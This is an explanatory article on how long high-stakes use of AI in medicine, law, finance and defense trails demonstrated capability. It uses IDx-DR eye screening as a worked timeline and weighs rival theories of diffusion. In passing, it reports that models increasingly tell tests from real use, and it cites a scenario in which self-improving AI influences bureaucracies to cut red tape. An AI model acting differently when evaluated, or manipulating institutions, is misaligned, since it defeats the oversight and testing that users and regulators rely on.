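# How long high-stakes use of AI trails demonstrated capability

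## What counts as a demonstrated capability, a deployment and a gap

The deployment gap in artificial intelligence (AI) is the time between a demonstration that a system can do a task and the point at which people rely on it for that task at some stated level. In medicine, law, finance and defense, the gap can last years. A program may match specialists on a test long before any hospital, court or bank gives it consequential work. Economists study the gap to learn when a technology will change output and jobs. People who work on AI safety and regulation want to know whether it leaves enough time to test a system, write rules for it and find its faults before an error harms someone's health or savings. The length of the gap depends heavily on which events mark its start and end, and published estimates can differ by years for that reason alone.

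### Where the clock starts

A demonstrated capability is performance that a system shows on a benchmark, on an exam or in a study outside routine work.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or cases with agreed answers, used to score different developers' systems in the same way. Messidor-2 is a small benchmark of 1,748 photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, taken by three French hospitals between 2005 and 2010. Benchmarks tend to give the earliest start date for a gap, because they are cheap to run and need no patient in the room. Using one to date a capability also requires choosing a pass mark. *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (Gulshan, Peng and colleagues, 2016), a Google study, compared Google's program with an older one by Michael Abràmoff of the University of Iowa and colleagues. On Messidor-2, the older program had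 a sensitivity (the share of diseased cases it caught) of 96.8%, but a specificity (the share of healthy cases it cleared) of only 59.4%. Google's program reached 96.1% and 93.9%, against somewhat different reference grades. A pass mark based only on sensitivity would date the capability to 2013, when the older program appeared, but one that also required high specificity would date it to 2016, because the older program would have sent about four in ten healthy people to a specialist.

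An exam score comes from a test that a profession wrote for people, such as a medical licensing exam. It is an appealing starting point because the profession itself chose the pass mark. But examiners leave many abilities untested because people who can answer the questions usually have them, such as noticing that a patient is getting worse or that a file is missing. A program with the same score may lack these abilities. Researchers call this a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability that people take it to measure. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described the general-purpose systems of early 2026 as "jagged", good at expert-level science questions but poor at recovering from basic errors in longer tasks. It also said that it had become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, which makes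 any test score weaker evidence of how they will behave at work.

In a comparison with human experts, the system and a group of professionals judge the same cases. This is probably the most persuasive of the usual starting points, though someone still has to decide the right answers. Gulshan and colleagues compared their program with seven or eight ophthalmologists and used the majority vote of those same ophthalmologists as the correct answer. On the larger of their two test sets, all eight agreed on only 19.6% of the images that the majority would have referred to a specialist. The 2016 result therefore showed only that the program could reproduce a panel's consensus about photographs. The team wrote that further research was needed to determine whether the program was feasible in a clinic or improved care.

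### Where the clock stops

Deployment is use in routine work with real patients, clients, money or military operations. This definition mostly excludes internal use, in which a developer runs its own model before or without releasing it publicly. Internal use still matters for safety, since a developer can use a model for a lot of work while nobody outside can examine it.

For everything else there are at least six places to stop the clock, roughly in this order:

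1. Public release, when people outside the developer can buy or download the system. The time from there until it is available inside a given institution is the access delay.
2. Official authorization, when a regulator permits sale or use for a stated purpose.
3. Payment, when an insurer, a client or a budget holder agrees to cover the cost.
4. First routine use, when one institution puts the system to ordinary work.
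5. Majority use, when more than half of the relevant professionals or institutions work with it.
6. Use without a person checking each output.

Many systems skip a step or take the steps in another order. A general-purpose chatbot that a law firm buys for research may need no regulator's permission, while regulators in the United States authorize a new medical device before its release.

Majority use is harder to establish than it looks. Adoption is the decision of a person or organization to use a technology, and diffusion is the spread of adoption through a profession or an economy. Surveys measure both fairly well, but they are much worse at measuring intensity of use, which is how much of their work people do with the system. If 60% of lawyers tell a pollster that they use AI, the profession might be drafting most of its contracts with it, or most of those lawyers might have tried a chatbot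 only twice. Surveys can also entirely miss the degree of autonomy, which is how far the system acts without a person checking each output, and the last stage on the list depends on it.

High-stakes use of AI is use in which an error could cause death, harm to health, loss of liberty or a large financial loss. It depends on the task, not the kind of institution. A hospital that has a chatbot word its staff newsletter is doing office work, but having the same chatbot write drug doses into discharge letters is high-stakes. Similarly, a defense ministry's use of AI is high-stakes when it helps choose targets, but not when it summarizes travel policy. Figures for "AI use in healthcare" or "AI use in defense" can include both kinds of use, which makes the gap look shorter than it is, because mistakes in office work are more tolerable and the work seldom needs anyone's approval. Some tasks are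 borderline, such as writing up a consultation, which looks clerical but could endanger the patient if the software leaves out an allergy.

### One chain with several gaps

Diabetic retinopathy is retinal damage caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness. AI detection of it is a good worked example because most of the steps have recorded dates.

Google's team trained its program on 128,175 retinal photographs, tested it in January and February 2016, and published the results on 29 November 2016. At the setting meant for screening, the program caught 97.5% of the cases needing referral in the larger test set and cleared 93.4% of the rest.

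The first system to win authorization was IDx-DR, built by IDx, a Coralville, Iowa, company founded by Abràmoff. It combined separate detectors for particular lesions of the disease, whereas Google's program learned from whole photographs and their grades. IDx ran its decisive trial from January to July 2017 and enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care offices. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) reported a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, above the targets of 85% and 82.5% that IDx had discussed with the regulator beforehand.

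An almost identical version of IDx-DR had scored a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory data set in 2016. Abràmoff and colleagues thought the ten-point drop in the trial likely came from a stricter reference standard (expert photographers, and pictures covering more than twice as much of the retina), novice operators, and enrolling patients in advance instead of selecting images afterward. The drop illustrates the problem of construct validity, because the laboratory test and the trial measured slightly different things under the name "detection of diabetic retinopathy".

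The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR 89 days after the date on IDx's request. The request is dated 12 January 2018 in the copy of the decision summary on Innolitics' *IDx-DR* page, and the FDA's list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, gives 11 April 2018 for the final decision. The FDA had named IDx-DR a "breakthrough device", which brings expedited review, as the University of Iowa (2018) reported that February. IDx-DR was the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the agency authorized in any field of medicine.

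Routine use followed within nine weeks. University of Iowa Health Care reported in *UI-developed technology diagnoses leading cause of blindness* that its diabetes clinic in Coralville began screening patients with the system on 12 June. The University of Iowa (2018) confirmed the month in an August notice and described the clinic as the first in the country to screen patients with the system.

Payment has no single start date. In March 2019 the American Academy of Ophthalmology's *CPT code for New Technology IDx-DR* advised practices to bill the test under an existing code for retinal photography, so some route to payment already existed. A dedicated code, 92229, took effect on 1 January 2021 with that year's edition of the standard US billing codes, according to the American Medical Association's *AMA releases 2021 CPT code set*. The price still varied by region. Contractors for Medicare,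 the federal insurance program mainly for older people, set it between $28.42 and $54.51, according to the American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Medicare carrier underprices new AI screening code*.

The next step in the chain appears in insurance claims. In *Characterizing the clinical adoption of medical AI through U.S. insurance claims*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2023) counted 15,097 claims under code 92229 by 1 June 2023. (They date the first approval to 12 January 2018, which is the date of IDx's request.) The code also covers competing products, and they estimate that their database holds roughly 40% of US claims, mostly from commercial insurers. Scaling up to all US claims gives a crude estimate of about 38,000 examinations in 29 months. Over thirty million Americans have a diabetes diagnosis, and leading medical societies recommend an eye examination every year, as *Determinants for scalable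 adoption of autonomous AI* (2023) notes. AI was therefore used for far less than half of the recommended examinations.

| Stop | Date | Time since Google's publication (November 2016) | Time since the end of the IDx trial (July 2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA authorization | 11 April 2018 | 16 months | about 9 months |
| First routine use | 12 June 2018 | 18 months | about 11 months |
| Dedicated billing code | 1 January 2021 | 4 years 1 month | about 3 years 5 months |
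| 15,097 claims in one database | 1 June 2023 | 6 years 6 months | about 5 years 10 months |
| Majority use | not reached by June 2023 | over 6 years 6 months | over 5 years 10 months |

The gap for this one task ranges from nine months to more than six years, depending on where the count starts and stops. Starting with the 2013 program would make the gap to authorization about five years. One column of the table counts from Google's paper and measures how long the capability took to reach patients from any supplier. The 16 months in that column are not time that Google's program spent waiting for approval. The other column counts from the IDx trial and measures how long one product took once its developer had evidence from real clinics.

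From its first day, the system worked without a specialist reading each photograph, which also departs from the usual order of stages. But its autonomy was limited. The FDA's summary warns that physicians should review the results and advise patients about referral, and *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) describes the system's role as picking out patients for a specialist to see, with the final diagnosis left to that specialist. The same article cites a manufacturer's report that over 1,000 clinics have the system, which measures adoption but not how often the clinics use it.

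### Systems that are still waiting

Most stages in the eye-disease chain have an end date because the system succeeded. Many demonstrated systems have not been deployed yet, and some never will be. For these systems, we can measure only the delay so far. Statisticians call such delays censored.

In an invented example, researchers demonstrate ten systems in the same year. Hospitals deploy four of them, after 1, 2, 3 and 4 years, and the other six are still unused after 6 years. The known delays average (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 4 = 2.5 years. The median for all ten systems depends on the fifth and sixth shortest delays. Both belong to unused systems, so the median is more than 6 years, and nobody can yet tell how much more. The 2.5-year average correctly describes the four deployed systems, but it is far too low as a forecast for the next system to pass a test.

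Censoring can also create a false trend. Suppose researchers demonstrate a second batch of ten systems five years after the first, and hospitals adopt them at exactly the same pace. One year after the second demonstration, an observer finds a single deployment in the new batch, with a delay of 1 year, against an average of 2.5 years in the old one. Deployment seems to have become more than twice as fast, but only because the slower deployments in the second batch have not happened yet. Comparing the share of each batch deployed within a fixed time avoids this error, and here it shows no change, since one system in ten reached use within a year in both batches.

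A related problem is selection bias, where the way researchers choose cases favors a certain answer. The FDA's list contains only devices the agency authorized, so delays measured from it leave out every product the agency turned down and every one whose developer gave up before applying. Dated case histories, including the one above, have the same weakness because people write them about systems that had some success.

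### Three things "shrinking" can mean

When somebody reports that the deployment gap is shrinking, the claim could be about access, about majority use or about human checking.

Faster access means institutions can get a new system sooner after its release. A hospital that already has a contract with an AI company may receive the next model as an update within days of its release. Faster majority use means most of a profession relies on the system sooner, which requires training, money and changes in how people work as well as access. Faster removal of human checking means it takes less time for institutions to stop reviewing each output, which could happen while the number of users stays flat.

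The delay before access and the delay before majority use can easily change by different amounts. If the access delay for some kind of system falls from two years to one month, while majority use still arrives ten years after release, the gap shrinks by 23 months on the first measure and not at all on the second. The time between access and majority use grows from eight years to almost ten.

Each of these changes carries a different safety risk. Faster access gives outsiders less time to test a system before someone uses it on a real case. Faster majority use exposes many more people to an unnoticed fault before the first complaints come in. Removing human checks takes away the person who might have caught an error, and it can happen years after a regulator has finished its review. A regulator can also speed up one of these changes and hold back another. For example, the FDA decided on IDx-DR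 in 89 days but still kept a physician's review of the results in its warnings.

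## Theories of why use trails capability

The best-known explanation of the deployment gap comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed economies only as fast as people and organizations could change how they worked. They expect the same of AI even if its capabilities keep improving quickly. Their theory should therefore be tested by how fast people come to rely on AI for real work, and a laboratory breakthrough is not evidence against it.

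### Four stages, four speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from research to economic effect into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, which learn from enormous collections of text to write and answer questions. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption and diffusion follow. If the technology is disruptive enough, diffusion may require changes to companies, laws and social norms.

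Each stage can go only so fast. Invention slows down where new knowledge requires experiments on people, as in drug testing or economic policy, because societies probably won't let researchers expand such experiments at will. Innovation slows down where errors have serious consequences and products have to improve through real use. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed only hours of games against itself to play chess better than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, but it took over two decades because safety limited how much larger each round of testing could be than the last. Adoption takes time because people have to change their habits and learn where a product fails. Diffusion can depend on changes that nobody can make alone. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still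 runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks of not modernizing it.

The stages also depend on one another. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, emphasizes that developers learn what to fix from the people who use their products. Slow adoption therefore also slows improvements to the product.

Narayanan and Kapoor think safety limits adoption most in consequential tasks. Developers can't foresee every condition a complex model will be used in, and they cite a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests and then missed two-thirds of cases. Regulation adds further requirements, such as the FDA's supervision of medical devices and the European Union's AI Act. So they expect AI to keep spreading slowly in these tasks, and its effects on the whole economy to take decades.

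*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) disputes the driving example. The AI Futures Project, the group behind a scenario of very fast progress called *AI 2027*, wrote it with the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. They point out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. They argue that the two decades reflect how inefficiently the software learned, and that future systems could learn much faster. Faster learning would shorten the innovation stage, but it wouldn't by itself supply the record of safe miles that a regulator or insurer may want. Serious crashes are rare, so measuring their rate takes a lot of driving.

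In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan paired each stage with a way to measure it: benchmarks for methods, uplift studies (which test how much a tool helps professionals in realistic work) for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for later adaptation. If this is right, a benchmark score is evidence about the first stage only, and there is no reason to expect the four measures to move together.

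### The evidence from prediction tools

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence for the safety limit is a list of about 50 applications of predictive optimization, which means using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and making a decision about them based on the prediction. The applications include predicting whether someone will commit a crime, file an insurance claim or mistreat a child. Narayanan and Kapoor report that most of them use decades-old statistical methods, usually regression on a small set of hand-picked inputs. They found few uses of more complex methods and none of transformers, the design behind today's language models. They conclude that diffusion in this area lags decades behind innovation, and that safety is a major reason.

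The list supports a weaker claim than that. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argued in *Against Predictive Optimization* that people should treat such tools as illegitimate by default unless the developer can justify how they avoid a set of recurring flaws. The team found 47 applications by reading 387 news articles, data-science competition descriptions and reports. This is a sensible way to find tools that deserve criticism, but it shows only which methods were in use at one point in time. Whether the lag is "decades" also depends on which newer method it is measured from. Random forests, a more complex method that the tools rarely use, date from 2001, but transformers date from 2017, only six years before the study. And regression may predict about as well as anything else from a small table of inputs, in which case an agency that keeps using it isn't late. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves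 write that more empirical work on the lag and its causes would be helpful.

It is also unclear whether the pattern holds for general-purpose language models. The AI Futures Project thinks it doesn't. A hospital that wanted a prediction tool in the 2010s had to hold meetings, pay a vendor, hire specialists to connect the tool to its records and send its doctors to training. A doctor who wants a second opinion from a chatbot just opens it. Alexander reports that he and a growing number of his colleagues do this regularly, often typing in a treatment plan and asking the model to check it for problems. On this account, Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most cautious institutions, but the most aggressive users will determine how quickly AI is adopted.

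*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that most tasks are mundane even in high-risk professions. It cites an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The AI Futures Project cites another survey, in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decision-making. These figures are too far apart for the surveys to have measured the same behavior in the same population, and neither survey shows how often the chatbot changed what a doctor did.

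The prediction tools are probably a good guide to formal institutional decisions, such as a court's adoption of a risk score that it must defend and apply to every defendant. They are a poor guide to professionals' own use of chatbots, where the access delay has nearly vanished. But because a doctor who consults a chatbot still reviews the answer and remains responsible for the treatment, fast uptake of this kind is weak evidence of how soon anyone will stop checking.

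### Electricity, older technologies and the personal computer

Much of the case for slow diffusion rests on history, and electrification is the standard example. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's summary of work by the economic historian Paul David, dynamos were widespread but their benefits did not appear in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station opened in 1882. Factory owners who simply switched to electricity gained little. The gains came after they redesigned the whole layout of the factory around the production line. They also had to find new ways to organize, hire and train workers, which took experiments across many industries.

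David counts the 40 years from the first central station to the rise in productivity. That rise came much later than first use, or even majority use, so the 40 years are not the time that factories waited before buying a motor. The example shows that a technology can be in wide use for a long time before organizations have changed enough to benefit from it.

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, 2010) estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. Lags were shorter for newer technologies, which favors the view that AI will spread quickly. The study measured each lag from a technology's invention anywhere to its arrival in a particular country. The average therefore includes long waits in poor countries, and it doesn't measure how long a hospital in a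 rich country will take to use a system after a successful test. Censoring may also exaggerate the trend toward shorter lags, because the slowest countries haven't yet adopted the most recent technologies and so have no lag to count.

Researchers still dispute whether generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) has spread faster than earlier technologies. One study found that 40% of US adults were using it by August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached 20% within three years. Narayanan and Kapoor object that most people used generative AI so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Computers were also expensive, whereas anyone could try a chatbot for little or nothing.

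Counting users and counting hours of use can give opposite rankings. In an invented example, 20% of adults use one new product for ten hours a week, and 40% use another for one hour a week. The average across all adults is two hours for the first and 0.4 hours for the second, so the second has twice as many users but a fifth of the use. Narayanan and Kapoor don't have data on hours of use for early computers, so they say only that generative AI has "quite possibly" spread more slowly than computers did. The evidence doesn't seem to support a stronger claim.

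*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI should be compared not to the personal computer but to social media, search engines and smartphones, which took off in years. It also points out that a survey of adults misses the use of AI through business software and probably misses the heaviest users. The criticism of surveys is good, but the proposed comparisons are less useful, because a social network could spread without any change to how courts or hospitals work. Its speed is much better evidence of how fast people try a technology than of how fast they trust it with something important.

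For the same reason, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* dismisses a popular chart of ChatGPT gaining 100 million users in two months. ChatGPT apparently had only 200 million users a year later. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. These figures are from 2025 or earlier, so they describe the start of AI's diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster.

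The LessWrong reply also objects that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about the technology, though it allows that the two might be completely right about diffusion. This objection matters a great deal for the question of how much AI will eventually change things, but institutions may well explain most of the length of the deployment gap.

### When unchecked use starts to pay

Some of the delay would exist even in an institution with no inertia, because a system can be good enough to impress people and still make too many errors to rely on. The acceptable error rate depends on how serious the consequences of an error would be.

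In an invented example, handing a task to an AI system saves $20 and an error costs $10,000. If nobody checks the output and the error rate is p, the average gain per task is $20 − p × $10,000, so unchecked use pays only when the error rate is below 20/10,000, or 0.2%. In general, the threshold is the benefit divided by the loss, so if an error costs only $500, the threshold rises to 4%.

Suppose the system starts with an error rate of 5%, which halves every year. Falling to 4% is a 1.25-fold reduction and takes about 0.3 years, while falling to 0.2% is a 25-fold reduction and takes about 4.6 years. The system is therefore ready for the task that allows 4% errors more than four years before the one that allows 0.2%, even though it improves at the same speed on both.

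Institutions add delays unrelated to the error rate, such as negotiating contracts and training staff. In the table, these delays are assumed to take three years and to start only after the system reaches the threshold.

| | An error costs $500 | An error costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for unchecked use | 4% | 0.2% |
| Time to threshold, errors halving every year | 0.3 years | 4.6 years |
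| Time to threshold, errors halving every six months | 0.2 years | 2.3 years |
| Total with institutional delay, errors halving every year | 3.3 years | 7.6 years |
| Total with institutional delay, errors halving every six months | 3.2 years | 5.3 years |

Doubling the speed of progress takes 2.3 years off the total for the serious error and almost nothing off the total for the minor one, where nearly all the delay is institutional. If an institution prepared while the system was still improving, the two delays would overlap and the total would be the longer of the two. For the serious error, that is 4.6 years at the slower pace and 3 years at the faster one. Still faster technical progress would not reduce the 3 years, because that is the institutional delay.

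Checking each output allows use to start earlier. If a review costs $8 of someone's time and catches nine errors in ten, then with a $10,000 loss the average gain becomes $20 − $8 − p × $1,000. This is positive once the error rate falls below 1.2%, after about 2.1 years. The review remains worth its $8 until the error rate falls to about 0.09%, after 5.8 years, when the errors it catches would cost less than that on average. A sensible institution would therefore start using the system with checks at 2.1 years and drop the checks at 5.8, although unchecked use would have been better than no use from 4.6 years. If a proper review costs $20 or more, as it might when a lawyer has to read every case that a brief cites, checked use never produces a gain, and the institution has to wait 4.6 years.

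The calculation leaves out how anyone learns the error rate. Under a common statistical rule, if a system makes no errors in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a system meets the 4% threshold therefore takes about 75 cases without an error, and the 0.2% threshold takes about 1,500. Demonstrating reliability takes longer as the stakes rise, even for a system that is already reliable.

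If the person now doing the task also makes mistakes, only the machine's extra mistakes should count against it, which makes the threshold easier to reach. Institutions don't always reason this way. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, complain of resistance to self-driving cars "despite their being safer than humans". Where this happens, better performance no longer determines the length of the delay.

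### Reliability on the tasks people bring

The illustration assumed that errors fall steadily on the tasks that matter to the buyer. There are reasons to doubt this.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions such as editing files or querying databases. They used twelve measures of reliability, based on how fields like aviation and nuclear power think about it. To measure consistency, they ran each task several times and calculated (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. They also checked whether agents still worked after someone rephrased the instructions or a software tool timed out, and whether the agents' stated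 confidence matched their results.

Rabanser and colleagues found that over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose quickly while overall reliability improved only a little. AI may therefore be further from meeting the needs of buyers who require predictable behavior than an accuracy chart suggests. Part of the overall reliability score depends on whether an agent takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time, which matters more to an auditor than to a patient. The score also leaves out the severity of harm, which the study reports separately because an average can hide a rare catastrophe. The study predates the models released in the second half of 2026.

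In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, gives a more general explanation of why test scores and results at work diverge. AI performance is jagged, or uneven across tasks, and a benchmark weights those tasks differently than any particular organization does. Gans shows that losses in deployment exceed losses on the benchmark exactly when the tasks an organization most often gives the system are the ones it handles worst.

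Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system makes errors on 1% of routine letters and 9% of unusual ones, and that a benchmark contains equal numbers of each. The benchmark error rate is 5%. In an office where 80% of the letters are unusual, the error rate will be 0.8 × 9% + 0.2 × 1% = 7.4%. In an office where 80% are routine, it will be 2.6%. The benchmark understates the error rate in the first office and overstates it in the second, so jaggedness alone doesn't imply that benchmarks overstate how well AI performs in use. They do that only if hard tasks are more common in use than in the benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues think something like this is true of skilled work. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify, which has improved rapidly, and its performance on open-ended tasks. In their own tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected research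 papers written by leading AI agents.

A related model explains why users might run into a system's weak spots more often than they expect. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) compares what an AI system knows to the pylons of a bridge, and its guesses to the spans between them. Suppose the bridge alternates between 2-meter and 8-meter spans, so the average span is 5 meters. A user crossing it spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters. A user who can tolerate an average of at most 6 meters should refuse to cross, even though the 5-meter average looks safe. Doubling the number of pylons cuts the spans to 1 and 4 meters, which makes the bridge safer, but the user still spends 80% of the distance on the longer ones.

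In the full model, the known points fall at random with density λ, and the expected error on a user's task is 1/(3λ), twice what a typical gap would suggest. A person who can't tell good answers from bad ones should adopt the system only if

q ≥ 1/(3λ),

where q is the net benefit of a correct answer divided by the cost of error. This has the same form as the threshold in the $20 example. If errors become twenty times as costly, q falls to a twentieth of its old value, and the system's knowledge has to become twenty times as dense before blind adoption makes sense.

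In Gans's model, people who can see which answers are reliable gain something at any density, even when blind use would be a mistake, because they can use the good answers and ignore the rest. Accurate signals of uncertainty could therefore shorten the gap in high-stakes work while raw capability is still too low for blind trust. Without such signals, people have to learn through experience where a system fails, which can be slow when the tasks vary in many ways.

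Gans chose these assumptions partly because they make the mathematics tractable. Jaggedness persists despite progress in the model because new knowledge is assumed to land at random. A developer who trained a system on the cases where customers find errors would fill in the longest gaps first, and the jaggedness would shrink. Gans treats such training as a separate kind of investment, which he calls regularity.

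### Fitting a system to each workplace

A system can be accurate enough and still cost too much to adapt. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* estimates how often this happens in computer vision, where software interprets images. The researchers picked 414 tasks from a US government database of occupations and asked people who do them how accurate a system would need to be. They compared the cost of building such a system with the wages it would save.

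Their example is a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their work checking food quality. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost. Across the whole economy, only 23% of vision work, measured by pay, would be worth automating. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. But if a supplier could spread the cost by selling one system to an entire industry at competitive prices, the share worth automating could rise to as much as 88%. For most of this work, then, the delay would depend more on whether someone finds a way to sell the technology widely than on what it can do.

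The critics' best argument against these explanations is that language models are already general. The AI Futures Project thinks using one is nearly as easy as consulting a junior colleague, so there is much less to customize. *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that models now write much of the code that used to make customization expensive, including about 90% of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A general model can also reach people inside software they already have. The AI Futures Project's example is Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. In 2025, after an untested update, Grok produced abusive posts for hours. Its owner took it down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions. This is evidence that users don't always wait until a product has been shown to be reliable, though most of those questions were presumably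 low-stakes.

Companies still customize AI for particular uses. *Short Takes #2* describes Ambience, a company whose software writes medical notes. Cardiologists record information differently from general practitioners, so the company had to design separate workflows for many specialties, using several models. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* reports that OpenAI has sent engineers to work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere. This suggests that OpenAI didn't expect a general model to fit into every business without help.

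Part of the difficulty is tacit knowledge, which people in an organization have but have never written down. A hospital's staff may know which laboratory results tend to arrive late and which surgeon wants a phone call. No model can learn this from public text. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers may have to learn such things separately in each industry, or even each organization, and that privacy rules and trade secrets will stop them from pooling what they learn. *Lab vs. Life* suggests that people who expect fast progress would probably answer that AI might adapt itself to the job, whereas earlier technologies forced people to rearrange the job around the machine. Such adaptation would shorten the integration delay considerably, but someone would still have to give the AI system access to the organization's records and staff.

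### Liability, payment and competition

The $20 example treated the institution as one decision-maker who keeps the savings and pays for the errors. In practice, one party often keeps the savings while another pays for the errors. If a hospital keeps the $20 and the doctor carries the whole risk of a lawsuit, the doctor gains nothing, so the highest error rate the doctor can accept is zero. Fortune (2025), in an article on AI adoption in India, describes a general pattern in which projects stall when organizations leave users to judge the outputs, manage the errors and decide for themselves when a system is safe.

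Liability can also be too weak. Suppose a firm pays for only a tenth of the $10,000 loss and its clients absorb the rest. Its threshold rises from 0.2% to 2%, and unchecked use becomes profitable after 1.3 years instead of 4.6, while the harm from each error stays the same. Courts and legislatures can therefore lengthen or shorten the gap even if the technology doesn't change. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* lists malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation among the main things that keep doctors from handing decisions to a chatbot.

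Payment can also separate costs from benefits. A clinic that buys an eye-screening system bears the cost, but much of the benefit goes to patients who keep their sight and insurers who avoid paying for later treatment. The clinic has little reason to buy until an insurer agrees to pay a workable price. IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease, got its own billing code almost three years after the FDA authorized it. Improving its accuracy would not have moved that date by much.

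Competition might weaken these barriers. *Lab vs. Life* notes that people who expect fast progress could also argue that startups, lightly regulated countries or companies willing to ignore rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws, could outcompete more careful organizations. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies also fear lawsuits and public backlash, and that poorly controlled AI is too error-prone to make business sense. Both effects are real, and which is stronger probably depends on whether customers can see the errors. Customers soon notice if a delivery company keeps losing parcels, but bad legal advice may not come to light for years, and in the meantime the faster and cheaper firm takes the clients.

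The AI Futures Project also argues that the typical hospital or law firm hardly matters to its forecast, which depends mostly on adoption by AI developers, governments and armed forces. Developers face little regulation and already use their newest models internally, so the usual barriers barely apply to them. The argument is persuasive for developers' internal use but weaker for governments and armed forces, where the evidence in 2025 was largely a survey of government employees and $800 million in US defense contracts. A contract shows the date of payment but not how much of the work anyone has entrusted to AI.

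Fast internal use matters to the argument because it could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In 2025 the AI Futures Project expected this to begin within two to ten years and to produce systems capable enough to clear the remaining obstacles, such as by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor think that better technical design can't remove bottlenecks outside the system. But in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote, Narayanan defended the framework only "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and named recursive self-improvement as a possible cause. In November Kapoor and colleagues announced STABL, a nonprofit laboratory to gather evidence on the pace of diffusion and what holds it back. The original essay had asked for more such evidence 19 months earlier.

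## Trials of AI with real patients, doctors and lawyers

A trial removes most of the institutional delay that Narayanan and Kapoor emphasize, because by the time it begins, the clinic has agreed to use the system, somebody has paid for it and the staff have access to it. If people still do no better with the system than without it, delay can't be the reason. Trials are therefore the best evidence on how much of the deployment gap comes from delay and how much from ability that doesn't carry over from tests to actual use. But the tested model may be out of date by the time the results appear.

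### Members of the public with a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, found an especially large drop in performance from test to use. They gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom written scenarios about someone who falls ill at home. Each person named the conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

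The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used chatbots, each running on a different large language model (LLM): OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service (NHS) website.

Given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models and named relevant conditions more often, so the models didn't help on this task.

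Some of the loss came from users leaving out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message lacked necessary information, and only seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two users described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and one got the correct advice to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Users often didn't choose the right condition even when a model suggested it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and users' final answers were only slightly more accurate than the full list of suggestions.

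The usual tests did not predict this. The researchers gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on questions about a scenario that fewer than 20% of its users got right. They also tried using another language model to play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their success on a scenario didn't predict how often real people would succeed on it.

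None of the participants was ill, which could bias the result in either direction. Someone with a real headache knows more about it than a written scenario contains, but may also be frightened. The models date from 2024, and Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether better ones would help real users or only widen the gap between the models' scores when tested alone and their users' scores.

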